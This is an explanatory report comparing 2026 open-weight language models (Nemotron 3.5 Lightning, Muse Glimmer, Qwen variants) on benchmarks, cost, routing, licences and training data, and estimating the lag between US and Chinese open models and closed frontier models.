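- An escalation router starts every task on the cheap model and moves it to the strong one if a judge sees lasting difficulty.
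- A prefill router, which developers train on their own kind of work, uses a language model's internal calculations about a request to predict which model will answer it correctly.

LangChain, an American company that makes software for building agents, tested the escalation router on 145 tasks involving customer support, investigating technical faults, and work across email and messaging (Tangedipalli and Singh, 2026, *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*). The tasks averaged 6.3 model calls each. Each task started with Lightning, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged every completed turn. After two bad verdicts in a row, Switchyard passed the rest of the task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

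| Setup | Cost of one run | Cost of each completed task | Tasks completed correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 alone | $11.45 | $0.092 | 86.0% |
| Lightning with escalation to Opus | $3.00 | $0.026 | 80.0% |
| Lightning alone | $0.72 | $0.006 | 77.7% |

Routing cut the cost by 74% and lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Opus received 7% of the calls but accounted for 68% of the spending, because an Opus call cost about 87 times as much as a Lightning call. The judge accounted for another 21%, and Lightning, which handled the remaining 93% of calls, accounted for about 10%.

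Routing with Switchyard cost about four times as much as using Lightning alone and completed 2.3 percentage points more of the tasks, which is less than the 2.7 points by which individual runs varied. Tangedipalli and Singh say they cannot conclude that routing beat Lightning alone. Their result is better evidence for Lightning than for the router. Many of the tasks were fairly easy, so a harder set might show more benefit from calling Opus.

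Opus completed about 12 more tasks per run than Lightning and cost $10.73 more, or roughly 89 cents for each extra task. That is trivial if a failed task loses a customer, but a lot if someone can simply try again.

Tangedipalli and Singh also give a way to rule out routing. For routing to save money, the cheap model must handle a share of turns greater than the judge's cost divided by the difference in cost between the two models. Here that share was $0.64 / $10.73, or about 6%. If the stronger model had cost only $1.20 per run, the share would have been an impossible 133%, so routing could only have lost money. The judge also adds about 0.7 seconds to each turn.

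LangChain belongs to Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, so it is not a neutral tester, though it did report the unfavourable comparison. Briski described Nvidia's internal tests more favourably, writing that Switchyard kept "frontier-level accuracy" at nearly one-third of the cost of Opus 4.8 alone. A six-point loss, as in LangChain's test, would fit that description only loosely.

Nvidia's own examples for Switchyard also offer evidence about who leads in open models. To show that different models suit different tasks, Nvidia used a benchmark of difficult computer work on which three Chinese models had different strengths. DeepSeek V4 did best overall, Kimi K2.6 was better at machine-learning tasks, and Qwen3.5 397B was better at mathematics and science. In a coding test by the American company Cognition, Claude Opus 5 was paired with a cheaper model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and the pair came within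 2.8 points of Opus alone at about 28% lower cost. Nvidia was evidently willing to recommend Chinese open models for this kind of work, although Lightning is a much smaller model with a different purpose.

### Licence, data and training

Lightning's licence is OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. The licence lets people use, modify and share the model, including for profit, and places no restrictions on the model's output, so a company could train a competing model on Lightning's answers. These terms are looser than Kimi K3's.

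Nvidia published much more than the weights, but under several different sets of terms.

| What Nvidia published | Terms | What they allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, including the base model | OpenMDW-1.1 | Commercial use and modification |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | Mostly CC BY 4.0 | Reuse by anyone who gives credit |
| Main pre-training datasets | Nvidia's own data agreement | Training one's own models, without passing the data on |
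| Code and training recipes | Apache 2.0 | Commercial use and modification |

The agreement for the pre-training data is much stricter than "open data" suggests. Users have to apply for access, and Nvidia can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Users then have 14 days to delete every copy. Nvidia's product page calls Nemotron "truly open source", but *LLM Info* contradicts this because the data is restricted and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has not approved the licence. Nvidia also trained Lightning on some private datasets, including material from commercial suppliers, so outsiders can study and reuse most of the process but cannot repeat it exactly. They can still learn far more about Lightning's training than about Muse Glimmer's.

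Nvidia first trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens of text. The collections it lists as the foundation total about 12 trillion, so the model probably saw some of the material more than once. Nvidia then trained the parts that predict several tokens ahead, fine-tuned the model on examples, and used reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, coding and tool use. It released one of the datasets for coding agents, Nemotron-RL-Agentic-Terminal-Pivot, alongside the model.

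According to vLLM, Nvidia distilled Lightning from Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia states that it used no distillation for the base version of Lightning, so the distillation came later, whereas Muse Glimmer learned from its teacher during pre-training. The model card dates the project from December 2025 to May 2026, and the newest training data is from May. Kimi K3 came out in July, so it could have influenced the launch of Lightning but not the decision to build it.

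Nvidia trained Lightning partly on data generated by earlier Chinese models. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion tokens of new text for the pre-training data that Lightning shares with Nano. Later training stages included about 1.9 million mathematics examples from a version of DeepSeek V3.2, nearly 1.3 million conversations from Z.ai's GLM-5, and material from Kimi K2. Nvidia also relied heavily on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and it lists smaller datasets that involved closed models such as GPT-5.5.

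Nvidia, an American competitor, used the Chinese models as teachers, which is some evidence that they were already strong before August 2026. Their licences were evidently loose enough to allow it. Open weights can narrow a gap between countries in this way, since each side can learn from the other's models. Nvidia found that some of its teachers, which it did not name, occasionally gave answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It used keyword filters to remove the examples it could detect.

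## Tests against Chinese models of the same size

Kimi K3 is far too large for the computers that Meta and Nvidia had in mind, so the direct competitors of Muse Glimmer and Lightning in early August 2026 were two mid-sized models that Alibaba's Qwen team had released in April. Qwen3.6 27B is a dense model like Muse Glimmer, and Qwen3.6 35B is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, like Lightning. Google's dense Gemma 4 31B was an American alternative. At exactly 4 bits per weight, each of the five models needs between 13.5 and 17.5 GB for its weights, so a computer that can run one of them can usually run the others.

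Muse Glimmer was slightly behind Qwen3.6 27B overall but better at using tools. Lightning was clearly less accurate than Qwen3.6 35B. Four days after Meta's release, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, which was far ahead of both American models.

### What the benchmarks measure

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real problems from software projects. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the problem is gone.
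- MCP-Atlas: questions that the model must answer using more than 20 connected services, such as GitHub and Notion. Another AI model grades the answers.
- τ-Bench: customer service. The model talks to a simulated customer and has to follow the company's rules. In τ³-Banking, a newer and harder version, it must also search a bank's documents.
- DeepSearchQA: 900 hard research questions that the model answers by searching and reading web pages.
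- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, usually with ten options.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level, which experts checked to make sure that a web search would not easily answer them.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1: 89 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands, such as administering a system or training another model.

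### The developers' scores

All the scores below are percentages. An empty cell means that no comparable result was available.

| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Lightning | Qwen3.6 35B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.0 | 77.2 | 66.6 | 51.6 | 73.4 |
| MCP-Atlas | 75.5 | 62.5 | 54.2 | | |
| τ³-Banking | 23.5 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 9.3 | |
| DeepSearchQA | 74.6 | 71.1 | 61.7 | | |
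| MMLU-Pro | | | | 81.9 | 85.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.5 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 75.4 | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7 | 60.7 | 43.4 | 24.6 | |

The first three columns come from Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Lightning's scores are the ones NVIDIA published for the 16-bit version. The scores for Qwen3.6 35B are Alibaba's, as reported by Intelligibberish (2026), an AI blog.

Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6 27B are practically tied on two of the best-known tests. They differ by six tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified and by one or two questions on GPQA Diamond. Muse Glimmer leads by 65 tasks out of 500 on MCP-Atlas, which is much too large a gap to be luck. Qwen's nine-point lead on Terminal-Bench is also substantial, though it represents only about eight tasks.

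Meta also ran the original τ-Bench, on which Muse Glimmer scored 78.0% for airline customers, 87.1% for retail and 94.1% for telecoms. Meta gave no scores for other models, so these results don't show whether Muse Glimmer was ahead of them.

Muse Glimmer beat Qwen3.6 27B on 17 of the 28 measures in Meta's full table, but that count depends heavily on which tests Meta chose. For at least seven of the measures, Meta used results from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. Muse Glimmer led on only two of those, compared with 15 of the other 21. The two groups of tests measure different skills, so this difference does not mean that Meta ran its tests unfairly. But developers tend to test what they have trained a model to do. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on simulated lives full of emails, contacts and calendar entries, and GAIA2, one of the tests on which it led, takes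 place in simulated worlds of the same design. Meta checked its training data for the test questions, but the model may still have benefited from training on the same format.

Qwen was also much better at operating a desktop computer from screenshots, scoring 75.6% on the OSWorld-Verified test compared with Muse Glimmer's 65.9%. Muse Glimmer was safer with private information. In a test of what an assistant reveals from its memory, it disclosed something inappropriate in 26.4% of cases, compared with 53.4% for Qwen.

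Lightning is harder to compare because Nvidia's model card contains no scores for other companies' models. Only two of the benchmarks above have results for both Lightning and Qwen3.6 35B. Qwen leads by 3 points on MMLU-Pro and by 22 points, or about 109 tasks, on SWE-bench Verified. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis has dropped MMLU-Pro from its ranking. Nvidia's claim of similar accuracy is based on PinchBench, which Meta treats as mainly diagnostic because it has only 24 tasks.

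Part of the 22-point difference may come from how each company ran the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a model works inside a program that lets it open files, run commands and see the results, and companies use different programs. TokenFeed reported that Gemma 4 31B scored 66.6% when Meta tested it but 52.0% in Alibaba's comparison. The weights were the same, so a different setup can apparently change a score by almost 15 points.

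A Hugging Face user's test also suggests that someone choosing a coding model should give as much weight to the agent program as to a few points on a benchmark. *90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using Qwen3.6-27B-FP8* describes running Alibaba's unmodified 8-bit weights on twelve modified gaming graphics cards, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent program. The score is nearly 13 points above the 77.2% that Alibaba Cloud announced. It is one person's result after three months of work, and the user did not test Muse Glimmer or Lightning in the same way, so it is weak evidence about which model is better.

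### Independent scores on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis avoids many of these problems by testing every model itself, with the same prompts and the same agent programs. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. Version 4.1.1 was current when Muse Glimmer and Lightning came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced it on 6 August with new AI graders, which changed most models' scores by less than a point.

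| Model | Score on version 4.1.1 | Date of the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38 | 10 August 2026 |
| Muse Glimmer | 35 | 10 August 2026 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 32 | 11 August 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 10 August 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 24 | 11 August 2026 |

The scores for the three dense models come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), and those for the two mixture-of-experts models from Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA has just released the first Nemotron 3.5 model* (2026). Raschka noticed the contrast with Meta's own table, where Muse Glimmer is mostly ahead of Qwen3.6, and thought a few days of use would show where it really ranked.

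Among these models, Muse Glimmer narrowed the gap between America and China. It scored 3 points below Qwen3.6 27B, while Gemma, previously the better American model, scored 8 points below. Muse Glimmer also scored 21 points above Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous open-weight model. But Qwen3.6 27B was slightly smaller and had already been available for three and a half months.

The table below shows where in the index Muse Glimmer lost those 3 points. It uses the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for version 4.1. The last column is each weight multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores.

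| Part of the index | What it tests | Weight | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6 27B | Effect on Muse Glimmer, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work in 44 occupations | 20% | 953 | 1,141 | about −1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at the command line | 16% | 51.7% | 60.7% | −1.4 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service at a bank | 14% | 23.5% | 16.7% | +1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 12% | 22.0% | 23.1% | −0.1 |
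| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 8% | similar | similar | about 0 |
| SciCode | Programming for science | 8% | 43.6% | 39.8% | +0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 0.0 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning about long documents | 6% | 80.0% | 73.3% | +0.4 |
| CritPt | Research problems in physics | 6% | | | |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not inventing answers | 4% | 18% | 51% | −1.3 |

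The effects add up to about −3, which matches the published difference. GDPval-AA results are Elo ratings, as in chess, so they have to be converted to percentages. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and a model's rating rises when they prefer its version. Human professionals' work has a rating of 1,000. The estimate of −1.9 assumes that 2,000 Elo points span 0% to 100%, the scale Artificial Analysis uses for a similar test in the current index. Under the usual Elo formula, a difference of 188 points means the judges would prefer Qwen's work about three times out of four.

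Although Meta designed Muse Glimmer as an agent, it was worse than Qwen at producing the kinds of reports and spreadsheets that people make for work, while being among the best models of its class on the bank customer service test. When it failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer 82% of the time, compared with 49% for Qwen.

The order depends on the weights given to each test. If τ³-Banking counted for 30% of the index and GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench for 10% each, Muse Glimmer would be roughly level with Qwen. Someone with one particular job in mind would therefore do better to look at the test that most resembles it than at a 3-point difference in the index.

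Lightning's 8-point deficit to Qwen3.6 35B is harder to dismiss. Nvidia's own scores are close to the independent ones (832 against 824 on GDPval-AA, and about 24% for both on Terminal-Bench), so its model card seems reliable. Lightning improved greatly on Nemotron 3 Nano, which scored 15 on the index and 7% on Terminal-Bench, but Lightning was still the least accurate of the five models.

### Whether Nvidia compared Lightning only with Qwen

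The Next Web says Nvidia compared Lightning with no American open model. Other coverage mentions a comparison with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but 송 attributes it to Artificial Analysis, which put that comparison at the top of its report on Lightning and gave both models a score of 24.

Besides comparing Lightning's speed with that of Qwen3.6 35B, Nvidia claimed in its technical launch post that Lightning had the best combination of accuracy and speed among small open models on the Intelligence Index. The Next Web was right about the named competitor, but Nvidia's wider claim also covers American models such as Gemma, which it didn't name.

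Qwen3.6 35B was an obvious choice for comparison because it was close to Lightning in size and more accurate than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Nvidia had included an OpenAI model in its 2025 comparisons for Nemotron 3 Nano, so it did not generally leave out American models. Its choice in 2026 suggests that it considered Qwen the strongest competitor for this kind of work, and the independent scores support that view.

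### Qwen3.8-27B

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August, with the same number of parameters as Qwen3.6 27B and the same Apache 2.0 licence as Muse Glimmer. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing" because open models more than 25 times its size scored only one point higher.

The new score was 17 points above Muse Glimmer's and 28 above Lightning's. Muse Glimmer had come within 3 points of the best Qwen model of its size, but four days later the gap was wider than before Meta's release.

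Alibaba also compared Qwen3.8-27B directly with Muse Glimmer. According to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, Qwen3.8-27B was ahead on all four benchmarks for which Alibaba gave both scores, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 73.0% against 51.7%. It also overtook Muse Glimmer on some tests where Muse Glimmer had held a smaller lead over Qwen3.6 27B. On IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.5%, compared with 77.0% for Muse Glimmer and 70.8% for Qwen3.6 27B. It is unclear from DataNorth's comparison whether Qwen3.8-27B also overtook Muse Glimmer on MCP-Atlas, Meta's clearest win.

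On the day the model was released, three days after Lightning, Nvidia promoted it as a way to run "frontier-quality" coding agents on its graphics cards. Meta was slower to acknowledge it. The company's technical report of 26 October still described Muse Glimmer as setting a new standard for its size, although the only Qwen model in the report's table was Qwen3.6 27B. That description was defensible on 10 August for some kinds of tool use, but by the time of the report a much stronger model of the same size had been available for ten weeks.

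Some users thought the new scores were misleading. In *Bench maxed*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one complained that Alibaba had set the model to its highest reasoning effort by default, which raised its scores but made it think for a very long time. Another replied that the first twelve hours with the model had been "life changing". Neither said how many tasks they had tried, so their impressions are weak evidence about accuracy. The complaint about effort is easier to check because Artificial Analysis later tested the model at several effort levels.

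### Reasoning effort and the cost of running each model

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, which has nine harder benchmarks and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of the index now uses private questions, making it more difficult for developers to train models on the test. Every model's score fell, so version 5 scores cannot be compared with those from August.

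| Model and reasoning effort | Score on version 5 | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 27B, extra high | 20 | 28.8 | $3.53 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, medium | 18 | 23.3 | |
| Qwen3.8 27B, low | 16 | 19.7 | |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 10 | 13.3 | |
| Muse Glimmer, high | 6 | 4.8 | $0.21 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 6 | 4.2 | $0.29 |

Artificial Analysis published the figures for all three models. The Qwen figures, from version 5.0.2, are in *Qwen3.8 27B*, the Muse Glimmer figures are in *Muse Glimmer*, and the Lightning figures, from version 5.0.1, are in *Nemotron 3.5 Lightningの知能、性能、料金の分析*.

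The complaint was partly right. Extra-high effort doubles Qwen's score over no reasoning and takes twice as long. But even with reasoning switched off, Qwen scored higher than either American model on mostly private tests, so long thinking and familiarity with public benchmarks cannot explain its whole lead.

Qwen3.8 27B is more accurate, but at extra-high effort it cost about 17 times as much per task as Muse Glimmer and took six times as long. These figures reflect the prices and speeds of companies that host the models, though the difference in time would be similar on a home computer. Qwen wrote 128 million tokens in the whole test and Muse Glimmer 39.5 million. On an RTX 5090, Nvidia measured 131 tokens per second for Qwen and more than 200 for Muse Glimmer. If the ratio of tokens were the same on a user's own tasks, Qwen would take about five times as long. That hardly matters for a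 coding job that runs overnight, but it would make a conversation with an assistant very slow.

Lightning's output costs a sixth as much per token as Muse Glimmer's, but the average task cost more with Lightning because it wrote about twice as many tokens over the whole test and users also pay for the text a model reads. Lightning compared much better with Qwen3.6 35B. In August, Artificial Analysis found that Lightning took about half a minute per task and Qwen3.6 35B took three and a half minutes, though Lightning was running on a server that was not yet open to the public. Someone with thousands of easy tasks might reasonably accept Lightning's lower accuracy for that speed.

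### Small models in late 2026

American developers caught up with Chinese ones at this size with Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 20 points on version 5 of the index, the same as Qwen3.8 27B at extra-high effort. Alibaba has since replaced Qwen3.8 27B with Qwen4 35B, another mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters.

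Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* ranks open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters on a newer index. Qwen4 35B and Inkling 2 Mini have the highest scores, followed by Nanbeige4.3-33B, another Chinese model, and then Qwen3.8 27B. On version 5 of the older index, Muse Glimmer scored 6 points, half the median for open-weight models in that size range.

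## The gap between the strongest American and Chinese open models

Most people who wrote about American models trailing Chinese ones had much larger models in mind than Muse Glimmer and Lightning. They also often confused the gap between American and Chinese open models with the gap between Chinese open models and American companies' closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) appeared on 9 August, a day before Muse Glimmer came out. It summarized *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The study gave results for only two open models, both Chinese, so it could not show whether American open models were behind Chinese ones.

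The gap between American and Chinese open models can change independently of the gap between Chinese open models and the frontier. When Anthropic releases a better closed model, Chinese open models fall further behind the frontier, but American open models get no closer to the Chinese ones. A better open model from Meta brings the two countries' open models closer together without moving the frontier.

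In August 2026, American open models were far behind Chinese ones. By December they were about three months behind, but the closest American model was Amazon's, and neither Meta nor Nvidia had released an open model as good.

### The largest open models in August 2026

Nvidia's strongest open model at the time was Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model released in June. In August, 박 described it as one of the better American open models but not as good as the best Chinese ones. Its American rivals included Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and OpenAI's year-old gpt-oss-120b. The Chinese leaders were Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August.

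According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the first four places on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on 1 September, and open models held the next four. The best open model was three points behind the top closed model and two points behind Claude Fable 5.

Those four open models were almost certainly all Chinese. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote that more than 20 Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one in mid-October if two American companies had not released new models that week. China's best open models were therefore close to the American closed models on this index and ranked far above America's open models.

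Scores that Amazon (2026) published on 1 December, when it launched its own open model, suggest that the gap between Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.3 was large. On DeepSWE, a test of programming by agents, GLM-5.3 scored 69.5% and Nemotron 3 Ultra 3.7%. On Briefcase-AA, a test of professional work, GLM-5.3 had an Elo rating of 1,498 and Nemotron 3 Ultra 879, so judges would prefer GLM-5.3's work about 97 times out of 100.

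Amazon had no obvious reason to favour Z.ai over Nvidia, and the Briefcase-AA ratings came from an independent leaderboard. But the newest tests exaggerate the difference in some ways. Their tasks are long and hard, and a model that nearly completes one may score the same as a model that makes no progress. On GDPval-AA, which covers more ordinary office work, GLM-5.3 led by only 87.4 to 78.7.

### How to express a gap in months

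Three points on an index mean little to someone who doesn't follow it, so researchers often convert a gap into time. The usual method takes an open model's score and looks for the first closed model that did at least as well:

lag = date of the open model's release − date when a closed model first reached its score

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds that Kimi K3 came out 95 days after the first closed model to reach its score. K3's weights were released on 27 July 2026, which would put the closed model's release on 23 April. He measured this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, because the tests in the better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version.

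By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, was only 71 days behind the frontier in 2024, closer than either of the Chinese models that caused so much worry. DeepSeek R1, one of those two, was 130 days behind when it alarmed investors in January 2025.

The result depends on the tests, however, and two government studies in 2026 used very different ones.

### The British study of cyber skills

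AISI tested only how well models carry out cyberattacks. It wanted to know how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the abilities of today's best closed models.

The first part of the study had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Some suited a beginner with a technical background, and others someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months.

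In the second part, the models had to complete a whole attack by themselves. One simulated company network had about 20 computers, and AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so here it was almost seven months behind.

The range of four to seven months comes from those two results. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the range was six to ten months. The gap had narrowed, but AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it may have underestimated them slightly. The study did not include Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet available.

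A four-month lag means that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. It does not measure how much better the newest closed models are. AISI found that two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that this result could not predict whether open models would make similar ones.

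### The American assessment of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its tests covered cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results with a statistical method from school examinations, item response theory. Students who answer hard questions correctly are probably able, and questions that able students get wrong are probably hard, so a computer can estimate ability and difficulty together. CAISI treated models as students. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of success is:

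p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI put ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and GPT-5.5 about 93% (12.5 to 1).

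V4 was close in ability to OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models over time and found roughly the same gap. Although CAISI compared countries and AISI compared open models with closed ones, they measured much the same gap, because China's strongest models were open and America's were closed.

### Why one model can have several lags

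Several estimates exist for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone.

| Source of the estimate | Tests | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, according to CAISI | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
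| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The estimate of 2.2 months comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open models on the Intelligence Index. CAISI's estimate is eight months, and much of the difference probably comes from whether the test questions are public.

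V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions that CAISI used, whose problems are public. V4 scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on a set of mostly private reasoning puzzles. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so although it works for a government that competes with China, it can't have picked them because V4 did badly on them.

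*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Any developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test, but the figures suggest that developers of open models gain more from doing so.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026 on its general index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, was six to seven months behind.

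A third cause is the timing of closed model releases. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change which one counts as the match and add months to the lag. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, according to the web page that tracks the Intelligence Index. A month later, R1 was 130 days (4.3 months) behind on Raschka's measure, though China had not gained half a year in that time. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, two people agreed that V4 Pro would be five months behind some closed models and eight or nine behind others, depending on the score that counted as a match.

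Fitting a trend makes the result less jumpy. Mozilla used data from METR, an American organization that measures how long a task a model can complete, judged by the time a human expert would need. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models needed to grow by that factor:

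5.5 × log₂ 1.74 = 4.4 months

Open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed models in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because one unusually good closed model would change both the ratio and the trend. Mozilla itself observed that the gap resets with each release cycle.

A benchmark also stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, because further progress no longer raises their scores and weaker models appear to catch up. This is one reason SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, divided its history of open models into eras with different benchmarks.

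A reasonable middle estimate is that Chinese open models were four months behind American closed models in mid-2026, and further behind on private tests and long cyberattacks. Every estimate counts from the day a closed model became public, so the lag behind what American laboratories had already built was longer. None of these figures applies to Nemotron 3 Ultra or any other American open model.

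### Muse Spark Open and Beam, October 2026

Meta's next large release was Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context window of a million tokens. It runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which together have a terabyte of memory, too little to hold Kimi K3's files.

Muse Spark Open appears to be Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta had promised in August, with extra safety training. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta's engineers explain that this training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when people run it without Meta's other safeguards, and that the model has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, a newer closed version. Lambert reports that some observers thought the safety training had damaged the model, since it came out after 1.3 but was weaker.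 He thought it much more likely that Meta had started from 1.2 and that the model had lost only one point on the Intelligence Index.

Meta therefore kept its promise, though it took more than nine weeks rather than "the next few weeks". A few days before Muse Spark Open, it unveiled two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Lambert placed behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Meta could evidently build a much stronger model than the one it released openly, so American open models were weak in 2026 partly because of what companies chose to publish.

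The licence is also more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. According to Lambert, companies with total revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in their products, and anyone who builds a product on it must display "Built with Muse". Some terms cover the model's output, so it isn't clear whether developers can safely use that output to train another model.

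*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) claims a lead only among American models. Meta would probably not have added "US" if it had the best open model in the world, so the title comes closer to admitting that it doesn't than anything Meta published about Muse Glimmer. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, compared the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores published by Meta and other companies and found that Muse Spark Open did not match the top Chinese models.

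Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open model from the Nvidia-backed American startup Reflection AI, did not either. Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October and published the weights on the 16th, the day after Meta's release. It presented Beam as a way to save money, since the model finishes a task in fewer tokens than others of its size. Beam's target was GLM-5.2, according to *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June and had already replaced it.

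On 17 October, Lambert wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had "in many ways" shrunk by roughly half. This was a judgment about usefulness, not a calculation. In his view, American open models had gone from hardly mattering to anyone who needed top performance to being "behind but relevant".

He ranked Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and below Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July. Chinese developers therefore passed Muse Spark Open's level between those two releases, which puts Meta roughly two and a half to four months behind. If the gap had just halved, it was previously five to eight months, which fits the poor results of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

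The gap narrowed partly because major releases in China had paused. Lambert noted that neither Moonshot nor Z.ai had released a major model since K3 and GLM-5.3. Within three weeks, on 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Nemotron 4

Nvidia's attempt to build one of the world's best open models was still unfinished in December. The Information had described the trillion-parameter model in August, and according to 박, it would be about twice as big as Nemotron 3 Ultra. In August, Nvidia had settled some of the data and design but had not begun the final training, and the earliest likely release was late autumn. The American startup Prime Intellect had supplied 300,000 simulated environments for training the model.

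Nvidia announced the Nemotron 4 family on 1 December but released none of it. The first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027, and Ultra and a new Lightning will follow, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes Ultra as the larger version for the most complex planning, so it is presumably the trillion-parameter model.

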